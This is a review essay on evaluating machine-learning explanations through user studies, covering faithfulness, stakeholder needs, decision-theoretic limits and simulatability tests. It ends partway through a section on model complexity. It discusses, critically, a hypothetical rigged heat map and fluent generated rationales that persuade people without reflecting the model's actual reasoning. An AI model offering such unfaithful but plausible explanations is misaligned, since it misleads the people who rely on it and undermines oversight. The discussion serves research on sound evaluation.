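# Judging explanations of machine-learning models by asking people

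## What people are asked to judge, and the three levels of evaluation

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past data how to turn an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a recommendation to lend or refuse. Many accurate models combine so many numbers that not even the people who built them can follow how a particular output was produced. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Whether an explanation meets that definition depends partly on its audience, so researchers test explanations on people.

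A model recommends that a bank refuse a loan applicant, and a loan officer makes the final decision. According to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes a toolkit of explanation methods, the officer wants to know why the model recommends refusal and what comparing the applicant with similar people could add. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built six versions of a loan-approval screen and had 288 people decide on eight applications each. One version had no AI, one showed the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the other four each added an explanation.

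A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On this screen it was a bar chart with one bar per attribute of the applicant. *Similar examples* are earlier cases that resemble the present one, here the three nearest applications in the training data. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output, such as the same applicant asking for a smaller loan. A *rule* gives conditions under which the model nearly always produces the same output. Two more forms are common elsewhere. A *concept-based explanation* describes the model in terms of ideas people recognise, such as "unstable income", instead of single inputs. A *rationale* is a written reason for the output, often produced by the model itself.

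Feature attribution did not produce the most accurate decisions, although Cau and Spano had expected it to. Counterfactuals appeared to raise the accuracy of participants' decisions overall, even though participants found them harder to understand. A bank that chose its screen by asking people which one was clearest might have rejected a version that helped.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Calling an explanation "good" can mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and *plausibility* for how convincing people find it. *Usefulness* is whether people do their work better with the explanation than without it.

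Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which an explanation is useful but entirely false. A model processes text, and its explanation is a heat map that is supposed to colour the words according to their importance. The designer has rigged the map to colour random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured words more convincing than the coloured punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The same thing happens unintentionally, to a lesser degree, whenever convincing explanations accompany correct outputs.

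Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a counterfactual may be perfectly faithful and still useless if it tells people to change something they cannot change, like their age. That is true for a refused applicant, but a regulator looking for age discrimination would find the same counterfactual very useful. Usefulness therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation.

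Plausibility without faithfulness is the more dangerous combination. A separate text generator trained on reasons that people wrote will produce fluent reasons, but nothing ensures that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness without plausibility also misleads. If a model has learned a nonsensical pattern from flawed data, a faithful explanation will look nonsensical, and a person who marks it down is grading the model rather than the explanation, as Nauta and colleagues note.

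People can tell very little about an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right about ratings, but less obviously right about tasks in which people use the explanation to predict the model's output, because the researcher then compares their answers with what the model did. Faithfulness is also not necessary for every purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output may do without it.

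### Why anyone needs the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) begin *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by noting that many systems do not need to explain their decisions, such as software that places advertisements, sorts post by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding. Explanations are unnecessary either because mistakes have no serious consequences, or because people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system even though it is imperfect.

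They argue that the need arises from *incompleteness*, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Incompleteness means that the people who set the model's goal could not state everything they wanted, which leaves a bias that nobody has measured. By contrast, engineers can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it.

A bank can tell a loan model to predict who will repay, and it can measure how often the model errs, but it cannot specify fairness in the same way. It can set rules to protect particular groups, but there may be biases it never thought of. A loan officer who sees the model's reasons might notice one. Doshi-Velez and Kim give similar cases. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. No engineer can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Scientists want knowledge,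 which they cannot specify in advance. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that someone has to settle case by case.

The argument is persuasive about why people want explanations, but it does not show that a given explanation will expose the problems that the formal goal left out. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could hide them. On this view, studies need to test whether people who see an explanation catch those problems, which can't be determined by asking whether they liked it.

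### The three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized two ways their field evaluated interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and looked for the best model in that class. Both approaches relied on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it", which was often reasonable but gave no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

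*Application-grounded evaluation* uses real people on real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. If the full task takes too long, experts may do part of it. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps. This level requires the most expert time and the most careful experimental design. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it to anyone with a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests whether the system does its intended job.

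*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses people but gives them a simplified task. Lay participants can do it, so the pool of participants is larger and the study costs less. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change that output. This suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, where the experimenter needs to control how hard the task is. But the task has no end goal, such as a correct diagnosis, so the researcher has to decide what counts as doing well.

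*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people and instead uses a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. It costs little and needs no approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or the measure, but also when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

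Some researchers defend formal measures more strongly. Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments against user studies: other researchers can rarely replicate them, a small change of settings can generate thousands of explanations, too many for any study to evaluate, and people favour simple explanations close to what they already expected. The last objection is the most serious because it is the problem of plausibility again. It applies more to studies that ask for opinions than to those that test whether participants can do a task correctly.

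Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021), in *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, evaluated explanations of one credit-scoring model at all three levels. They compared its general explanation, a small decision tree, with that of a rival method on a set of about 10,000 home-equity credit records. The rival did better on the formal measures. It used two rules of two conditions each and agreed with its model on 99.96% of cases, while the tree used eight rules of three conditions and agreed on 89.95%. They then interviewed seven loan and risk officers from banks in Malta for about an hour each. Most of the officers said that more features would have improved the explanations, even though explanations with fewer rules and conditions score better on the formal measures.

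All seven officers also agreed with the model's recommendation. Demajo and colleagues read too much into this when they took it as confirmation that the explanation was correct and easy to understand. The officers may have followed the recommendation itself, and they had no means of checking the explanation against the model. They were also working with unfamiliar data, so even this application-grounded test differed somewhat from their ordinary job.

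For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the main open problem was whether results at one level carry over to another. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. A program could then use the table to find what tasks that need similar explanations have in common. Filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers still treat the levels separately, and improve scores on formal measures without checking that these measures correlate with any benefit to users.

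The term "proxy task" has changed meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim head their third level "No humans, proxy tasks", so for them a proxy replaces people. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use it to mean a simplified task that people do, such as predicting an AI's decision from its explanation instead of making the decision themselves. That is close to human-grounded evaluation, except that the participants may be experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues also speak of laypeople performing proxy tasks. From here on, "proxy task" means a simplified task that people do, and "formal measure" means a score computed without them.

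### How often researchers test explanations on people

Papers on explainable AI seldom test their explanations with people, though estimates of how often they do differ greatly. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A keyword filter for signs of human testing left 253. The team read those, set 16 aside as off topic, and confirmed a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the original total. Suh had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% at a pessimistic guess, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

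The 0.7% figure is better read as a minimum. The filter searched only titles and abstracts, for a word like "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the filter would remove a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but no other matching phrase. It would also remove a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, and all of them count as untested in the 0.7%.

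Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But the error could be larger than tenfold. They cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, who read the main text of 312 papers and found a user study in 22% of them, about thirty times the rate in the Scopus search. Part of the difference comes from which papers each team counted. The 312 papers all introduced an explanation method and appeared at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, whereas the Scopus search included any paper or preprint with the search terms in its title or abstract.

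A newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues falls in between. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from recent years of three big machine-learning conferences, and 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. The share was about 19% at a computer-vision conference and 20% at a language-processing one. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22. The count did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

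One in ten to one in five is a much better guess than one in 140 for the share of new-method papers at the main AI conferences that test their explanations on people. Suh and colleagues' most reliable finding may be about the papers they did read. Of the 237 on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts used the language of human testing, 109 had not tested their explanations on anyone. Tests with the right people are even rarer. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found used domain experts, or about one in twenty of all the papers that introduced a method.

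## Deciding whom the explanation serves and whether it could help

Before recruiting participants, a researcher has to decide whom the explanation is for. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of people with a stake in an AI system. Users, such as loan officers, work with its output. Developers build it. Affected parties, such as loan applicants, patients and defendants, are subject to the decisions. Deployers bring the system into an organisation, and regulators set the legal and ethical rules. One person can belong to several classes.

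Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that recommend explanations as a way to give these people what they want. The team listed 29 wants, from fixing bugs to giving informed consent. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help but did not test the claim. The list is also weak evidence of which class of people wants what, because when a publication did not name a class, the team chose one, mostly by common sense.

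One of their distinctions affects how to design a test. A regulator wants a lending model to be fair, and also wants to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help the regulator tell, but a discriminatory model still discriminates until somebody changes it, however good its explanation. A study for regulators should therefore include both discriminatory and fair models, and count how often participants tell them apart.

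### Matching the measure to the need

Developers usually want an explanation to help them find what is wrong with a model. A study could count how many distinct ideas they correctly recognise in the model, but Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, find it more compelling to measure how much the model improves as a result. Loan officers and doctors want to make better decisions, so the measure is the quality of their decisions, including when the model is wrong. To test explanations meant for auditors, researchers can plant a known bias in a model's training data and check whether participants identify it. Hullman and colleagues tried this test with a language model in place of the auditor.

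People affected by a model's decision may want two different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant who hopes to be approved next time needs to know what to change, and the test is whether the changes they choose lead to approval. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong needs grounds for an objection. For that purpose, a researcher would count how often participants spot an improper reason when there is one, and how often they object when there isn't.

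Deployers want people to accept the system they have paid for. Acceptance is easy to measure but a bad guide to quality, because people would accept a poor model if the explanation were persuasive. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reviewed 58 papers on who uses explanations and why, and found that persuasion was one of the aims. They left it out of their own list of needs because it was the company's aim rather than the user's.

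Suresh and colleagues also object to inferring people's needs from their roles at all. Some earlier schemes call both doctors and patients "consumers" of a diagnostic model. The doctor uses the model's output to choose a treatment, and the patient uses it to decide whether to accept that treatment, but they need different explanations because they know different things. People in different roles can also have the same need. Most papers treat debugging as a job for developers, but the people affected by a system's mistakes often notice them first.

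They instead describe what a person knows separately from what the person needs. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant from a district that banks long refused to serve may know something about a lending model's data that its developers do not.

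One framework sorts people's needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The middle level has seven objectives: improving a model, complying with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data is used, learning about a subject, and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps a loan applicant contest a refusal and helps a loan officer decide whether to follow the model.

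The levels help a researcher choose what to measure. Goals are too vague to measure directly. Tasks suit a numerical comparison of similar methods, such as two kinds of feature attribution, because every participant can do the same thing. For a large system, Suresh and colleagues recommend studying an objective by observing participants and talking with them, since they will pursue it in different ways.

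They also use the scheme to find substitutes for participants who are hard to recruit. For example, medical students could stand in for doctors because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. This is reasonable if people need only that knowledge to use the explanation, but less so if they also need experience with patients, and the scheme provides no way to tell which is the case.

Of the 58 papers, 21 discussed the need to improve a model and 21 the need to justify an action, but only seven discussed the need to contest a decision and six the need to find out how one's data is used. Researchers who covered these last two needs mostly argued that the law should protect them, and did not develop methods to help.

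### Which qualities matter for which use

If needs differ this much, an explanation that is good for one use may be poor for another. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important twelve qualities of an explanation were for each of six uses. The uses were improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with its help, adjusting its behaviour, learning about a subject, and auditing.

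The first group of respondents was 35 experts on explainable AI, 32 of them researchers. The team found them by writing to 25 well-published researchers and asking them to pass the survey on. Each expert considered one of five applications: personal investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The second group was 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets, and they considered only the investment application. The team first used pairs of explanations for film recommendations to teach them the twelve qualities, and admitted only those who got at least half of the exercises right. The crowd workers did not rate model improvement because most had no experience of it.

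The table gives average ratings for five of the qualities. *Completeness* means that an explanation covers everything the model uses, or helps people understand many of its outputs. *Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. The averages include ratings from both groups, except for model improvement, which only experts rated.

| Quality | Improving a model | Assessing what it can do | Making decisions | Learning about a subject | Auditing |
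|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Conveying the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.06 |

Faithfulness was rated near the top for every use. Completeness varied more, from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for making decisions. An auditor needs to know everything that might influence the model, whereas a decision-maker usually deals with one case. Auditing also had the lowest rating for ease of understanding, probably because auditors have time to work through an explanation. One expert said that in a similar use, adjusting a system's behaviour, the user "has time to stop and think for a while".

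Respondents also gave high ratings for every use to conveying the model's uncertainty and to *translucence*, meaning that an explanation makes its own limits clear. Few existing methods offer either. The two groups disagreed about explanations tailored to the individual, which crowd workers rated at 3.88 on average and experts at 3.14.

These are opinions about imagined situations, and the team did not recruit anyone in either group as an auditor. The loan-approval experiment by Cau and Spano showed that what people find clear can differ from what improves their decisions. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications, but the survey had about seven experts for each application and could easily have missed a real difference.

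Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that a researcher could score a method on each quality and work out which uses it suits. They expect explanations that show similar examples to do well for decision support and badly for auditing, because they are easy to understand and convey uncertainty well but are neither stable nor complete. The ratings are too close together for this weighting to work well. A method that got full marks for ease of understanding and uncertainty and zero for stability and completeness would earn 54% of the available points for decision support and 48% for auditing, even though it scores zero on the quality that most distinguishes auditing.

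The survey is more helpful for choosing which qualities to test. For example, if a decision-maker needs to know when the model is unsure, participants can try to tell from the explanation which predictions are uncertain. Liao and colleagues point out that the usual simplified task, predicting the model's output, would not test this.

### When two people need opposite things

Sometimes the same explanation cannot serve two people. Langer and colleagues mention a job applicant who gets a low score on a selection test and asks why. The applicant needs an explanation specific enough to help raise the score, but that much detail would show the applicant, and anyone the applicant talks to, which answers earn points. The employer uses the test because high scores are supposed to go with good work. If later candidates could give the right answers without being any better at the job, the test would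 become useless to the employer.

A researcher could give the explanation to half of the rejected applicants and let them all retake the test. If those who received the explanation improved more, it would have helped them. The employer would also need to know whether they did better work once hired. If they did not, the rise in scores would measure how much the explanation had harmed the employer's hiring.

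Langer and colleagues say that how to resolve such conflicts depends on the context and on moral and legal judgement. An experiment could show how much applicants gain and how much accuracy the test loses, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up for that gain.

### Turning a need into a decision task

Knowing who needs an explanation does not show that it could help them. Hullman and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new explanation method to name a decision that it should improve, and to write that decision down in a form that allows calculation. This takes four things:

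- the *actions* open to the person, such as ordering a biopsy or not;
- the possible *states* of the world, one of which is true but unknown at the time, such as whether the patient has the disease;
- a *utility*, which is a score for each combination of action and state;
- the available *information*, usually the features of the case (the details that the model receives as input), the model's prediction and the explanation.

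The researcher also needs data on how often each state occurs with each piece of information. Hullman and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these frequencies and always picks the action with the best expected score. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the score of action *a* in state *s*, *x* for the features, and E for an average over cases. Two scores mark out the range of what is possible:

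baseline = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

benchmark = E over *x* of { max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) given *x*] }

For the baseline, the reasoner knows only the *prior* (how common each state is overall) and has to choose the same action for every case. The benchmark lets the reasoner see the features and choose a different action for each case.

Writing a need down like this can show whose interests a study serves. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant who looks for changes that would get the loan approved. The utility depends only on how close the model's new prediction comes to the one the applicant wants. It ignores how hard the changes are to make, and it gives the highest score to a change that wins approval even if repayment becomes no more likely. A lender would want a different utility, as would the employer in the selection test example.

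### A biopsy example

Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it always scores 0.5. Patients fall into two equally large groups, one with a 0.1 risk of disease and the other with a 0.7 risk. The average risk is 0.4, so ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average, while ordering none scores 0.5, which makes the baseline 0.5. A reasoner who can tell the groups apart orders biopsies only for the high-risk group, averaging 0.7 there and 0.5 in the other group. The benchmark is the average of the two, 0.6.

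Hullman and colleagues call this difference of 0.1 the *theoretic value of explanation*. It is the most that people can gain over the best single policy by using the features to tell cases apart, so an explanation that only helps them use the features can't add more. The name is a little misleading, because the calculation doesn't involve any explanation. The limit no longer holds if the doctor also knows things that are not among the features, such as how the patient looks.

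Doctors already know a lot, so some of this gain may not be available. The *human-complementary value* is how much the features would add for an ideal reasoner who already has the human's judgement. Suppose that doctors working alone order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group. Half of all patients then get a biopsy, and 58% of those have the disease, so the doctors average 0.54. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them. Seeing the features as well would raise the score to 0.6, so an explanation could add at most 0.06.

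The *behavioural value* is the difference the explanation actually makes, which a researcher finds by running an experiment with and without it. If the explanation led the doctors to order biopsies for 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group, they would average 0.57, and the behavioural value would be 0.03, half of what was available. The behavioural value is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse.

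Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the first two values from existing data and paying for an experiment only if both are large enough. The two values can be very different, as in their house-price example. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cut an ideal reasoner's average pricing error by 24.2 percentage points, compared with knowing only how prices vary in general. When the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, the same features cut the error by only 9 points. The researchers have since applied the approach to data from two earlier experiments with people.

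People can gain from an explanation even when its theoretic value is low. Suppose doctors order a biopsy for everyone, which scores 0.4, and an explanation teaches them to separate the two groups perfectly. Their score rises by 0.2, twice the theoretic value. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when people start below the baseline. But telling the doctors to order no biopsies would have produced half of that gain. If an experiment reported only the improvement, all of it would appear to come from the explanation.

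### How much the answer depends on the scores

The value of the features depends as much on the utility function as on the patients. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues scored a needless biopsy −100, no biopsy −10 and a justified biopsy 0. With those scores, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 90%. Neither group in the example has a risk that high, so the ideal reasoner would never order a biopsy and the features would be worth nothing. The 2026 revision uses gentler scores, with 1 for a justified biopsy, 0 for a needless one and a fixed score for no biopsy.

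Real doctors disagree about such scores, and one doctor may weigh a missed disease differently in a young patient and an old one. Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for every threshold of risk at which a doctor might start ordering biopsies, and reporting the lowest result. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the lowest result is always zero. A doctor with a threshold of zero would order a biopsy for everyone, so no features could improve the decision. In the two-group example, the features are worth nothing at any threshold below 0.1 or above 0.7. The calculation becomes informative if doctors first agree on a plausible range of thresholds.

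With real hospital records, Hullman and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, close to the invented example. The features were chest X-rays, and the state was whether the patient's heart was working abnormally, which they determined from two blood tests using age-specific thresholds from medical guidelines. They did not have doctors' decisions about biopsies, so they used a rule-based model that worked from findings in radiologists' reports. This substitution makes any estimate of what the X-rays could add to a doctor's judgement much less certain, but it does not affect the 0.12.

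The 0.12 is also a less firm limit than it seems. Every X-ray is different, so a reasoner who had seen each one together with its blood tests would know every answer and score perfectly. To prevent this, the team grouped similar X-rays and showed the reasoner only the group each X-ray belonged to. They chose the highest-scoring grouping whose score on fresh cases was within 0.01 of its score on the cases used to learn the frequencies. A doctor who looks at the actual X-ray sees more than the group and could do better than the benchmark. Hullman and colleagues therefore say that participants in a follow-up study should see the grouped information too. That would make the comparison fair, but participants would no longer be doing the task that doctors do.

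### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations

Most explanation methods compute something, such as a bar for each feature, from the features of a case and the model's prediction. Hullman and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind has no value to the ideal reasoner.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without knowing the true state, the original is at least as useful as the second for any decision. Someone with the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so those two are at least as useful as all three together. Adding the explanation can't make them less useful either, because the reasoner can ignore it, so the two sets are equally useful. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for this reasoner, because the model computed it from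 the features.

This applies even to similar examples, which seem to bring in new facts about past cases. A person may never have seen those cases, but the ideal reasoner already knows how often each outcome goes with each set of features. Any benefit from such explanations must therefore come from the ways in which people fall short of the ideal. Hullman and colleagues describe three kinds of limited reasoner:

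- *Misinformed* reasoners get less out of the features than is there. A chart of the most important features might help if reading it takes less effort than working out what the features imply.
- *Misoptimising* reasoners know the right probabilities but do not reliably choose the best action. If the chart agrees with their own understanding of the problem, they may conclude that the prediction is probably correct and follow it more consistently.
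- *Uninformed* reasoners know nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes go together. They have no way to judge whether the chart makes sense, so they need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

A researcher should therefore be able to say which human limit an explanation is supposed to overcome. A doctor who reads X-rays well but has no time needs different help from a layperson who cannot read them, and testing an explanation on one may reveal little about whether it helps the other.

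The result applies only when the features and the prediction completely determine the explanation. This holds when the question is about the patient, but not when it is about the model itself. Two lending models might refuse the same applicant, one because of income and the other because of ethnicity. An auditor who sees only the application and the refusal cannot tell which model made the decision, but a faithful explanation could reveal it. In auditing and debugging, an explanation may therefore contain information that even an ideal reasoner lacks.

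### Needs without a clear right answer

Contesting a decision is harder to put in this form than ordering a biopsy. The applicant can appeal or accept. The state should be whether the refusal was wrong, but that could mean that the applicant would have repaid, that the bank broke its own rules, or that the model used an improper reason. If the bank refuses the loan, no one finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. In an experiment, researchers could build in broken rules or improper reasons and so know the right answer. Even then, the score would leave out the idea, which Suresh and colleagues found in the legal literature, that people are owed reasons out of respect for their autonomy, whether or not an appeal would succeed.

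An explanation meant to further scientific understanding is hard to judge when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, Suresh and colleagues mention someone who wanted to learn what makes a good surgeon from a model that predicted surgeons' future performance. A researcher could create artificial data with known causes and see whether participants discover them, but a method that helps people find planted causes may not help them find something new.

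Hullman and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to invest in, and that it may be unclear which utility to use. They think a worst-case calculation can help to some extent. They leave to future work the other roles that explanations might play where decision theory does not fit.

Jessica Hullman described the framework on a statistics blog in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, and one reader responded that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a black box, however accurate. An explanation might then be worthwhile because it persuades the radiologist to use the tool, even if the resulting decisions are worse than the tool's own. The framework can account for this if the researcher treats the choice of whether to use the tool as one of the actions.

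In a harder case from another reader, an AI adviser correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics, and the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women. Some students would enrol out of indignation. They would do worse on the measure of regret but would be acting on values that the measure leaves out. Jessica Hullman agreed that a full account should give explanations credit when the decision problem itself is wrong. She doubted that this excuses much of the existing research, which in her view struggles to state clear goals even where they are possible.

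That is a fair complaint about the research, but the student's case is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting explanations, which is that people cannot write down everything they care about. A method that requires a complete utility seems to leave out the situations where explanations matter most. The conflict is smaller in an experiment, because a researcher can plant a flaw that the model's formal goal ignores and give participants points for catching it, though this works only for flaws the researcher has thought of.

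## Testing whether people can predict the model

A loan officer who understands a lending model should be able to predict what it will recommend for the next applicant. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that people can predict its outputs. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output for it and a changed version of the input, and predicts the output for the changed version. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to think up the change themselves, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people the changed input because that is easier to do on a large scale.

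Researchers can check participants' predictions against what the model does, but participants can score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Hase and Bansal argued that no earlier study had isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions, and they designed much of their procedure to guard against high scores that have other causes.

### Choosing and balancing the cases

The researcher needs one set of cases to teach participants about the model and a different set to test them. With a single set, participants could remember the outputs or read them off the explanations. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies in which people saw explanations of the same cases they had to predict. All participants should also get the same cases, or one group may do better only because its cases were easier.

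The test cases must then include as many wrong outputs as right ones. One of Hase and Bansal's models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time. A participant who knew nothing about the model but always judged the person's income correctly would also have predicted its output about 83% of the time. On a balanced set, the same participant would score 50%. Counterfactual simulation also needs a balance between changes that alter the output and changes that don't, so Hase and Bansal arranged for the output to stay the same after half of the changes. Participants therefore could not do well by always answering "no change". The drawback of balancing is that participants see a model that is wrong half the time, which is more often than a model anyone would use at work.

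### Measuring the baseline

People learn a lot about a model just from seeing its inputs and outputs, so before showing any explanations, the researcher should let participants study the teaching cases with the model's outputs and then measure how well they predict its outputs on new cases. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the output for 16 or 32 others. Without this step, the researcher would credit the explanations with what participants learned from the examples.

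Hase and Bansal then had the same people study the same examples with explanations and predict the same test cases again. They concluded that any improvement must come from the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people may also improve because they are repeating the task. The objection is sound, since no group in Hase and Bansal's experiment repeated the task without explanations. Colin and colleagues put different people in each condition, which removes the problem but requires more participants, because some people are better at the task than others.

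Another group saw a placebo explanation, a heat map computed from the image with no information about the model. If any colourful picture makes people pay more attention, this group should improve as well.

### Teaching and testing

When participants study examples with explanations, they should see the same number of examples for each method. Hase and Bansal took the examples away before the test, and some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A test like this partly measures memory. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the examples during the test, and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study that alternated between teaching and testing.

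In forward simulation, researchers have to remove the explanations before the test, because an explanation of a test case can give away the answer. LIME, a common feature-attribution method, shows the predicted probability, so a participant who sees "87% likely to earn over $50,000" already knows the model's output. Even with the number hidden, the output can be obvious if most of the explanation's bars point towards it. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a heat map that encodes only the model's output. It might colour the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for the other. Participants would soon get every answer right without learning anything about how the model works.

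In counterfactual simulation the explanation can stay on the screen, because it concerns the original input and the question concerns the changed one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out in symbols. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's output for it, *x*′ the changed input and *e* the explanation of *y*. The person *P* makes two predictions:

without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

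with the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

Only *e* differs between them. The answer can still leak if the explanation includes the change that the researcher asks about, which is a real possibility when the explanation is itself a counterfactual.

Participants should have to answer every question. Some explanation methods produce rules that apply to only a few cases, and these methods would score well if people could skip all the other cases.

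### Calculating the gain

Write *A*₀ for the accuracy of people's predictions without explanations and *A*₁ for their accuracy with them. The *simulatability gain* is the difference, and the normalised gain divides it by the largest improvement that was possible:

gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If people's accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, they gain 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the normalised gain is 12/40, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% is only 3 points but has the same normalised gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduced a normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, with a language model making the predictions instead of a person.

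Normalising makes comparisons between easy and hard tasks fairer, but it also magnifies noise when people are already good at the task. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the normalised gain is −100%. Colin and colleagues divide one accuracy by the other instead, which gives 1.2 for the rise from 60% to 72% and 1.03 for the rise from 90% to 93%. The three measures can rank the same methods differently across tasks, so a study should always report both accuracies.

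### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Some models are simple enough to show in full, so that people can work out the output for themselves. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied what makes this harder. They used sets of if-then rules about the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. Their longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives examples of the rules. One is, in effect, to recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

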